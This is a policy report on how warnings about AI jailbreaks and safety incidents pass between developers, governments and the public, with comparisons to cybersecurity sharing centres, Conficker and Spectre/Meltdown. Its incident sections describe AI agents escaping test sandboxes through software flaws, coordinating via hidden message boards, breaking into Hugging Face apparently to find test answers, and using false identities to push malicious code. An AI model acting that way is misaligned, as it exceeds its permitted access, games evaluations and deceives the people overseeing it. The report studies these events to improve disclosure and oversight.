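That tool, FLARE-AI, first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise it asks for up to 30 pieces of information, six of them required, and produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can keep the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. FLARE-AI does not store a central copy, so breaking into it would not expose everyone's unrepaired flaws.

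Barton-Cooper could have used such a tool to notify every affected developer at the same time, but it could not have made SpaceXAI reply, and it does not establish whether a report is true. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs", and coordination takes staff who can follow up with a company that isn't replying.

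Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would check who was submitting, grade each jailbreak against a common standard, and tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers could publish after an embargo, and the clearinghouse would publish how long each developer took to repair its models. FLARE-AI can already send reports into the process run by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated software repairs since 1988. Extending that process may be quicker than founding a new body, provided AI developers agree to take part.

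For now, warnings are most likely to pass between rival developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member has no way to know whether the others received the report.

### Noise, dangerous details and impostors

Developers have reasons to keep these channels narrow, including the number of weak reports. In the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, eight companies excluded AI reports without a demonstrable impact, seven excluded behaviour they expected from the model, and five excluded results that could not be reproduced. The last exclusion has some support, since many of the successful attacks in the Gray Swan contest failed when the organisers reran them.

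Barton-Cooper and Gleave's evidence also supports the developers' case. One of them combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. If one team can find that many, a developer that invites everyone to report could receive thousands of variations on the same few tricks, and would need to group them before anyone could judge which were new. But the same result means that attackers can also find jailbreaks easily, so developers would be unwise to ignore the reports to save time.

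According to Piao and colleagues, Google gives two further reasons for excluding jailbreaks: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and preventing all of them may be impossible. The first reason works for rude language but not for help with weapons, which can harm other people. The second may well be true, but a developer can still fix the jailbreaks it knows about. Google has also argued that such fixes take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, citing methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI also see value in bounty programmes for such bypasses.

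A stronger reason for secrecy is that the details of a jailbreak could help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. They accept that an NDA should cover full prompts and harmful answers. But they object to permanent silence after a company has fixed the flaw, when a general description would let the public and officials see how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies fix them.

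The worry about impostors is plausible but has less evidence behind it. An attacker could presumably apply to a bounty programme under a stolen identity, as North Korean operatives have done to get jobs. However, an impostor who sends a jailbreak to a company's inbox learns very little. The risk is greater when the company gives the reporter something in return, such as a model with fewer safeguards or a collection of other people's jailbreaks. A developer can therefore accept reports from anyone and check identities only when people want special access.

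### When companies do not answer

The researchers' complaint about companies' silence is better documented. Besides Barton-Cooper's case, Piao and colleagues describe an earlier team that told several companies how hidden characters in a text could mislead their language models. The team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

Well-connected researchers can get developers to listen, but the developers don't always fix the problem. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests unreleased models for several developers. He says companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables and never guarantee a fix. Developers rate the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and a high rating embarrasses the company that gives it. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a public scale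 for rating cyber jailbreaks, which could make such disputes easier to settle.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also contributes, because a written record of a known danger could help a victim prove negligence. This fear could explain an automated reply, but so could an understaffed safety team. The claim that companies bury findings is equally hard to test, because an NDA can hide a quick repair as well as a neglected report. Published repair times would help distinguish the two.

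### Employees who want to warn outsiders

Employees can see flaws that no outsider could find, but confidentiality agreements limit whom they can tell. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them much, because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks the employees feared were not illegal.

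California's SB 53 goes further, but Sayidali and colleagues say that it protects safety disclosures only when they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who discovers that a deception test has stopped working would struggle to show that the fault meets this threshold. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of workers who qualify.

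A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would set a lower bar for protection by covering employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force later disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. Both proposals were still before Congress in August.

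Chuck Grassley's office says the bill responds to NDAs and severance agreements that discourage disclosures to the federal government. An employee who told a rival's safety team about a flaw in both companies' systems would probably have much weaker protection. Whistleblower law can help employees report a concealed danger to officials, but it is a poor substitute for a company's permission to warn its competitors.

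Going public can get officials' attention quickly. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for urgent action in September 2026, within days of warnings from Anthropic insiders that AI could end humanity. A general warning like this can start a political debate, but it does not identify a specific flaw that other developers could look for.

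Contact with outside evaluators is a quieter route, but a dispute at OpenAI has made it look riskier. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three safety employees around the start of October, and that two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside groups. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for an investigation by Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks. He said OpenAI told him he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. The other, Mikita Balesni, said he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

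OpenAI says that all three employees mishandled sensitive information more than once, that the violations went beyond work with an evaluator, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it fired them after "a thorough investigation". The public statements are not enough to establish who is right. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) regard the firings as a broken promise, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators less than three weeks earlier. Between them, these writers have worked inside a frontier AI lab and helped AI whistleblowers, and they take the employees' side.

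Even if OpenAI's account is correct, its remaining staff cannot tell from that account which conversations with an evaluator are allowed. Before an investigation starts, the company and the evaluator could agree on written rules for what a contact person may share and who decides in doubtful cases. The contact person could then answer an urgent question without risking their job, and the company could cite a specific rule if someone broke it.

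## How fast have warnings travelled in real AI incidents?

Four cases from 2026 have enough public dates to show how long a warning took to reach the people who needed it after the first sign of trouble. Recognising the problem could take far longer than warning others about it. In the best-documented case, OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble more than six weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The staff told Hugging Face on the same day they linked the break-in to their models.

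The table splits the first and last cases into two events each. "No date" means the published accounts for that entry do not establish a date, though someone may still have sent a private warning.

| Event | When it happened | Detection | Notice to affected party | Notice to government | Notice to rival developers | Notice to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview | By April | By April | Chosen defenders, April | UK AISI, April; US officials: no date | No date | April |
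| Alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | No date | No date | Anthropic, by 12 June | By 12 June | No date | No date |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI 19–20 July | 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; from OpenAI: no date | No date | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| UK AISI test | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, by 4 August | 28 July, as UK AISI is a government body | Anthropic, by 4 August; others: no date | 4 August |
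| Possible critical hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra | By 7 August | 7 August | No specific victim | No date | No date | 18 August |
| Escape from OpenAI's training environment | 20 September | 20 September | No date | No date | No date | By 27 September |

The column for rival developers is almost empty. Its only date belongs to Anthropic, which heard about the behaviour of its own model.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

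In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at computer security tasks. It first gave the model only to selected companies that run critical systems, so that they could prepare before others had similar tools. The following week UK AISI published its own evaluation, which found that Mythos Preview was about level with other recent frontier models on single hacking tasks, but better at combining them into a long attack. Rivals could read this as a warning about their next models, since their current ones already had most of the separate skills.

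This was the only one of the four cases where defenders heard about a danger before anything went wrong. Anthropic knew about the ability before release and could decide who received the model, so it could give some defenders a head start without anyone else's agreement. The approach leaves out everyone who isn't invited. Anthropic still restricted the later Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

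In the second Mythos episode, Anthropic's two most advanced models were withdrawn under export controls from 12 June to 1 July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave trace the withdrawal to the alleged cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, the version on general release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats it as part of a de facto licensing system.

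A warning clearly reached officials who could act on it. The public dates do not show who sent it, how long it took to arrive, whether Anthropic had a chance to check it first, or whether other developers received the jailbreak to try on their own models. If the jailbreak also worked on those models, withdrawing one company's products left the same weakness elsewhere.

### The Hugging Face breach

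In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the models off the internet, with some safeguards switched off. The models got out through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, gives an unusually detailed account of the weeks before and after:

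- **26 May:** Agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board to communicate with other agents.
- **27 June:** A security alert led responders to the hacking test and the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** After Artifactory crashed, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it, and took it offline.
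- **6 July:** OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Hacking tests resumed the next day.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again, and they later used a different flaw in Artifactory to get past the network controls.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
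- **19 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and told the company.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI's first problem was passing a warning within its own organisation. Other staff had seen the message board in May and June, but on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

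OpenAI notified JFrog much faster, a day after discovering that agents had taken over Artifactory. It moved quickly because the software industry has an established routine for reporting flaws, called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and the public later. A report that agents had begun to organise themselves had no equally obvious recipient. The quick notice did not prevent the breach, because the agents found another flaw.

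Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's side of the investigation. Hugging Face had caught the intruder and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which AI model had driven the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. By the time the two companies compared findings three days later, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials and come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The companies then matched their findings in less than a day.

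A hub could have allowed this comparison to happen earlier. Hugging Face could have used the hub to send the server's name to AI developers in confidence, and OpenAI could have searched its records for it. The time saved would have depended on when Hugging Face found the name. An earlier match could not have prevented the intrusion, which was over by then, but it might have stopped the agents that were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

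Hugging Face also lost time because it had no prior arrangement with the big AI companies. It wanted to use their models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model it could run on its own computers, and did in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders fuller access to its models. A network could approve such defenders before they need help.

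OpenAI's list of key events does not mention telling officials or rival developers. California's reporting law may not have required a notice, since nobody was hurt and the models misbehaved during a test. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more information and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face then published a 23-page account to which OpenAI had contributed, while OpenAI's own update was seven bullet points, as Fortune (2026) noted on 29 July.

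Some of the missing details would have helped anyone running a similar test. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the faulty program only in general terms, and it named the program as Artifactory a week later, on 28 July. OpenAI had a good reason to wait, because naming it at once could have helped attackers exploit a flaw that JFrog had not yet repaired. A private channel could have given other developers the name during that week, on condition that they used it only to protect their own systems. The announcement and its July updates also left out the message board, which other developers could have looked for in their own tests.

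### The UK AISI test

Four days after OpenAI's announcement, agents in a UK AISI test began acting against real people and organisations. The institute was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking skills. It ran seven models 122 times in total and deliberately gave them internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. The institute found no resulting harm.

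The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. UK AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its findings on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic issued a statement that day, so Anthropic knew by then. The institute gives no date for telling either developer.

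SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed malware in code proposed for a software project and warned its maintainer. The agent then used a second false account to discredit him. The maintainer knew neither of them but correctly believed Demir. An authenticated channel would have made it easier to decide whom to believe.

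Even a warning that arrives may not prompt quick action. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and another model had gone to extreme lengths to pass a hacking test. UK AISI had close contacts with OpenAI and was testing the same model, yet its agents still had open internet access four days later. The institute admits that it did not reconsider the risk of such access quickly enough as models improved. The two situations differed, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment, while UK AISI had opened its environment on purpose. A request to check internet access before the next hacking test might have worked better.

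Explaining the behaviour took much longer than reporting it. In August, UK AISI could not determine whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. It published a study of the causes on 23 October, 12 weeks after the first alert. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

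These results matter for training safer models, but other testers could have restricted internet access or searched their old records without them. UK AISI had recommended tighter limits on access in its first report. According to iTnews, it had also scanned about 40,000 past test transcripts for similar behaviour. A developer could have started the same kind of search on the day it heard about the behaviour.

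### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI halted part of its work twice after the Hugging Face breach. It first paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this pause to the breach and to early evidence that a coming model called Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability under the company's safety policy. OpenAI reached that view of Astra on 7 August and published it on 18 August. By then, it said, the two-week pause was over, but its largest planned training run was still on hold.

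A rival that relied on the announcement therefore heard about Astra 11 days late. The delay matters because a company close behind OpenAI could expect its next model to reach the same level. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It is unclear whether Anthropic knew about OpenAI's evidence. If it did not, it argued publicly that it had no need to pause without knowing what had just persuaded its closest rival to slow down.

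The second pause followed an escape on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* says that an internal research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported on 27 September that the model had reached a public chatbot service. The pause covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates it from 20 September to 1 October.

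On 21 September, the day after the escape, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common protocols for reporting incidents. By then the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, so its staff knew whom to call and could easily have sent a private warning. There is no public date for any such warning, either to those companies or to officials. Officials may have heard through the early-access framework set up under the June executive order, but its terms are secret.

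OpenAI published more technical detail on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company had set its strongest models to attack its rebuilt defences, and they found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Developers with similar environments could use these findings to test their own defences, but those who relied on the post got them almost five weeks after the escape.

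OpenAI's internal response is now much faster. By November, a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. The response plan in the Hugging Face report also covers notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline and does not mention rival developers.

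### What caused the delays

| Delay | Length | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff notice forbidden internet access, to Hugging Face breach | About 46 days | Failure to recognise and escalate the signs |
| Start of Hugging Face breach, to OpenAI connecting it with its models | 9 days | Late detection; separate investigations |
| OpenAI's alert, to notice to Hugging Face | About 1 day | Investigation |
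| First announcement of the breach by OpenAI, to public naming of Artifactory | 7 days | Caution about an unrepaired flaw |
| UK AISI's alert, to public report | 7 days | Investigation and contact with affected parties |
| OpenAI's judgement about Astra, to public announcement | 11 days | Unclear, possibly caution |
| September escape, to public news | Up to 7 days | Unclear |

The longest delay happened inside OpenAI, before anyone there knew they had a warning to send. Better links with rivals would not have fixed this directly, but they might have helped if another developer had already described agents leaving each other messages. Staff who saw the same thing in May would then have had a reason to treat it as serious. A network can improve detection in this way only if members report odd behaviour before it causes damage, when they have the least reason to think a report is worth legal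 review.

Caution is harder to measure, because companies rarely publish the advice that led them to wait. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes the clearest example. While dealing with the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI held back news that one of its models had turned a wiki page into a message board for agents. This incident was close to the behaviour that others needed to hear about. On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported further disclosures and a new internal process for staff to report safety problems.

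Lawyers also played an important part in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, worked to assist its outside counsel. Companies often organise investigations this way to protect the findings in later lawsuits. But the work also took time because investigators had to reconstruct what many agents had done, and the dates don't show how much of the time was due to the legal arrangement and how much to the reconstruction.

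The lack of a channel for sharing information best explains why Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated the same intrusion separately for several days. It may also explain why executives had to ask for details through the press. Hugging Face, JFrog and UK AISI were all outside the Frontier Model Forum's private exchange, and it is unclear whether any of its six members used it.

Public announcements partly filled the gap. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these to a faulty setting in an outside company's test environment. Meta also disclosed such an incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The timing suggests, but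 does not prove, that one company's openness encouraged others to check their records or publish what they already knew.

Anthropic also gave METR, the outside evaluator involved in OpenAI's dispute with its dismissed staff, access to records beyond those of the incidents themselves for an initial eight weeks. The agreement permits Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR.

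### What four public cases cannot show

These cases are public because something went wrong and someone chose to publish it. A jailbreak that one company privately reported to another within an hour, and that both fixed by the evening, would not appear in the public record, and nor would an escape that nobody noticed. The dates therefore cannot show how fast a typical warning travels, or whether most warnings are passed on at all.

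The cases are also too similar to represent the whole field, since all of them involve hacking ability or internet access, and all the models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. They offer little evidence of how fast a developer would report stolen weights, a flaw in its training method or a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon. Rivals might hear about such findings sooner because the danger is greater, or later because the details are more sensitive.

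Most of the dates come from the organisations that made the mistakes. OpenAI's report openly describes missed signals, and Hugging Face independently confirms parts of it, but OpenAI still chose which events to list. The cases do not prove that a faster warning would have prevented harm at another developer. The closest example is UK AISI, which had a public warning four days before its own incident and did not act on it in time.

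Developers could fill the largest gap by including in every incident report the date they first told another developer and the date they first told a government. They could do this without revealing how their models work. If both dates were blank, readers would know that the company had warned nobody, rather than warning others privately.

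## What have cybersecurity sharing centres achieved?

The cybersecurity field took decades to build the routine that OpenAI followed when it warned JFrog. Sharing centres, which are part of that routine, let competing companies share information about an attack while it is happening. There is much less evidence of how much harm the centres have prevented.

### How an ISAC handles an attack

The centres go back to May 1998, when President Clinton issued *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (The White House, 1998) on protecting the country's essential systems. According to a summary from the Office of Justice Programs, it directed officials to encourage the creation of a centre that would gather and analyse companies' information and pass it to industry and the FBI. NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications, says an ISAC also "sanitizes" the information, which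 includes removing details that would identify the sender.

Each industry formed its own centre. Financial companies founded FS-ISAC in 1999, the telecommunications industry followed in early 2000, and 19 technology companies announced the fourth centre in January 2001, according to Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001). FS-ISAC's members (banks, insurers and other financial firms) pay for a staff of analysts and can submit reports anonymously.

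Suppose a bank discovers at 9 am that a fake invoice has installed malicious software on an employee's computer. The first hours might go like this:

1. The bank sends the ISAC the file's digital fingerprint and the network address that the software contacts, and marks how far the ISAC may pass them on.
2. An analyst compares the report with others, removes the bank's name and alerts the members.
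3. Other banks block the address and search their records for the file.
4. A second bank replies that it received the same file from a different sender, and the analyst updates the alert.
5. If the attack spreads, security staff from several banks join a call to compare which defences are working.

The first bank has revealed almost nothing about its business, and the others can protect themselves before anyone understands the whole attack.

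### The 2015 Act and its lapses

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over information they share under its rules, and exempts what they give the government from public records requests. A separate clause deals with antitrust law. Sharing is voluntary, and companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

The Act also led to new tools for sharing with the government. *Implementation of CISA 2015*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, says that organisations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to share threat information. That seems unfair to the ISACs, some of which were already more than 15 years old.

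Congress has struggled to keep the Act in force. Its sharing provisions were due to expire on 30 September 2025, and they briefly lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse since then. The latest extension, part of a stopgap spending bill, runs only until 11 December 2026, according to The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026).

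Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Their best hope is the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a standoff of more than a year. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026).

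An AI network that relied on the Act could therefore lose its legal protection because of a dispute that has little to do with AI. A private contract like the Frontier Model Forum's would still bind its members during a lapse, though it can't stop outsiders from suing them.

### The government's automated feed

In 2016 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes warnings from computer to computer in real time. The warnings are mostly "indicators", such as an attacker's network address, in a standard format and without the sender's name. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), gives these figures:

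| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
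| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024, partly because of poor outreach, according to the inspector general. The number of indicators varied even more because it depended on very few contributors. One federal participant had supplied about 9 million indicators, and when it stopped sharing in 2022, the collection for federal agencies shrank by 99 percent.

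The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one contributor. A private security platform that joined in March supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal collection. Each share comes to about 4.4 million indicators, so the platform probably sent the same ones to both collections and the annual total counted them twice. Without the platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million.

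Large numbers of indicators aren't necessarily useful. An earlier review found that their quality was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. Participants have since told CISA that the volume is less of a problem than finding the indicators relevant to their industry. CISA now scores each indicator so that recipients can filter them. Some federal agencies still prefer to share only with other agencies.

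Sharing classified intelligence proved even less worthwhile. CISA sent 2,315 classified indicators to a few infrastructure companies in 2023. It sent none in 2024, after deciding that the technology and staff cost more than the results justified. This is a reason to doubt that classified warnings would be a large part of what AI companies gain from working with governments.

The feed costs about $1 million a month, and the evidence that it prevents attacks is weak. DHS OIG approached 135 participants, but only 10 gave feedback, none of them federal agencies. Those 10 called the feed useful and effective. DHS OIG also checked 34 unclassified indicators and found that CISA had shared them promptly. Neither finding shows how often recipients blocked an attack that would otherwise have caused damage.

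### Conficker: rivals against one worm

In 2009, competing companies went beyond exchanging warnings and acted together against Conficker, a worm, which is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Conficker appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw it exploited, and had infected at least a million computers by late December. Each day, the infected computers tried to contact 250 internet addresses that the worm generated with a formula. The worm's unknown author could send them new instructions by controlling just one of those addresses.

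Researchers worked out the formula, so defenders could predict the addresses and register them first. The security company FireEye had tried this against another network of infected computers in 2008, but could afford it for only about two weeks. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that DHS commissioned, describes how a larger group made the method work.

In late January 2009, Microsoft asked Neustar, which managed addresses ending in .biz, to block the ones Conficker would use. Neustar persuaded ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, to waive its registration fees. On 28 January, volunteers set up a mailing list. Many of the people they needed happened to meet in Atlanta a week later, at a conference on threats to the internet's address system. They included staff from Neustar and two other registry companies, Verisign and Afilias, which together controlled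 most of the main address endings. The Chinese authorities agreed to block Conficker's .cn addresses soon after a national holiday.

By 12 February, the group had registered every address that Conficker would try for the next 10 days. Members sent their data on infected computers to the Georgia Institute of Technology, which they accepted as neutral, and some limited how others could use the data.

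The mailing list started almost ten weeks after the worm appeared, but the first complete block came only 15 days later. Existing relationships probably explain much of this speed. "We all knew each other," one member told the Rendon Group, and another estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the same names would appear in similar efforts.

The author responded with a new version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread over 116 address endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to enlist organisations in more than 100 countries, some of which needed to check their national laws first. In March, human error left two or three of the older version's addresses unregistered, which helped the author move computers to the new version, nearly a million in all.

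The group blocked all the new addresses on 1 April. A week later, the author used direct connections between infected machines to install fake security software on computers running the new version. The blocks therefore mattered most for the millions of computers still running older versions, which had no such connections.

All but one of the 15 members interviewed thought the group had fully or partly succeeded in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. But they were judging their own work, and nobody ever identified the worm's author, so we can't know whether such an attack was planned. The group clearly failed to clean up the infections. At least five million computers still had the worm when the study was written, and members called this part of the effort an "absolute failure".

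Growth also strained trust within the group. By late March, at least 300 people were on the mailing list, and some members worried that the author was among them. The group split into smaller teams, which made decisions easier but left some members unaware of what others were doing. Keeping the group small had drawbacks too. One researcher who could have helped in the first month said nobody had invited him.

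Volunteers did most of the work, many of them at night and on weekends. They recommended that future groups hire two or three people to keep track of daily tasks. They also wanted more from the US government, which received information but, according to most of those who commented, sent little back. One member described the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", though federal money had supported some of the research that decoded the worm.

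### Spectre and Meltdown: a secret among competitors

The Spectre and Meltdown flaws required the opposite approach, because publicity would have helped attackers before a fix existed. The flaws came from a shortcut that modern processors use to save time. A malicious program could exploit it to read other programs' data, including passwords. The danger was greatest in cloud computing, where many customers share a machine.

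In June 2017, Google's security researchers told the processor designers Intel, AMD and Arm about processor flaws they had found. Google normally gives companies 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. Intel (2018) told Congress in a letter that Google extended this deadline to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies developing repairs. Processor designers, operating system developers and cloud providers, many of them competitors, kept the flaws secret for about seven months.

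Art Manion, who led the analysis of software flaws at the coordination centre CERT/CC, calls the process "reasonably successful" in his written testimony (Manion, 2018). He credits the companies with protecting many users at once through the major software and cloud providers, but thinks they worried too much about leaks and told too few people.

Some of the people left out were needed for the repairs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said some core Linux developers first heard rumours of the flaws in late October. Intel then told several companies that distribute Linux, but did not let them talk to each other until the last week of December, so they developed different repairs for the same problem. Debian, a widely used version of Linux maintained by volunteers, was not told at all (Kerner, 2018, *Linux Kernel Developer Criticizes Intel for Meltdown,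 Spectre Response*).

The US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, also learned of the flaws from the public announcement. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* (2018) reports that only IBM said it had contacted the government beforehand, while some Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, had received advance notice. Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before the announcement scheduled for 9 January. But outsiders noticed that developers were preparing unusual fixes, and The Register published a story on 2 January. The companies announced the flaws the next day.

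Several fixes then caused new problems. Intel's first updates made some computers unstable, a Windows update stopped some machines with AMD processors from starting, and another let any user take complete control of a computer. Manion blames these faults on the technical difficulty and, in some cases, a lack of time to prepare.

Intel argued that telling more people would not have sped up repairs and would have increased the risk of a leak. The Linux developers' experience contradicts the first claim. Telling more people does generally increase the risk of a leak, but in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years, Manion knew of no leaks by the government's response teams and only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had notified. He recommends shorter embargoes when more organisations need to know. Telling governments very late is also risky. Microsoft's programme for warning them five days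 before publication would have been too late if the information had leaked six days early.

The companies did better with later versions of the flaws. Arm told DHS about one before publication, according to *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018). Kroah-Hartman said Intel gave Linux developers proper notice of another. Windows and Linux developers also began fixing bugs for each other through a private channel. The first embargo had forced rivals to find out whom to contact. AI developers could do this without waiting for a flaw on this scale.

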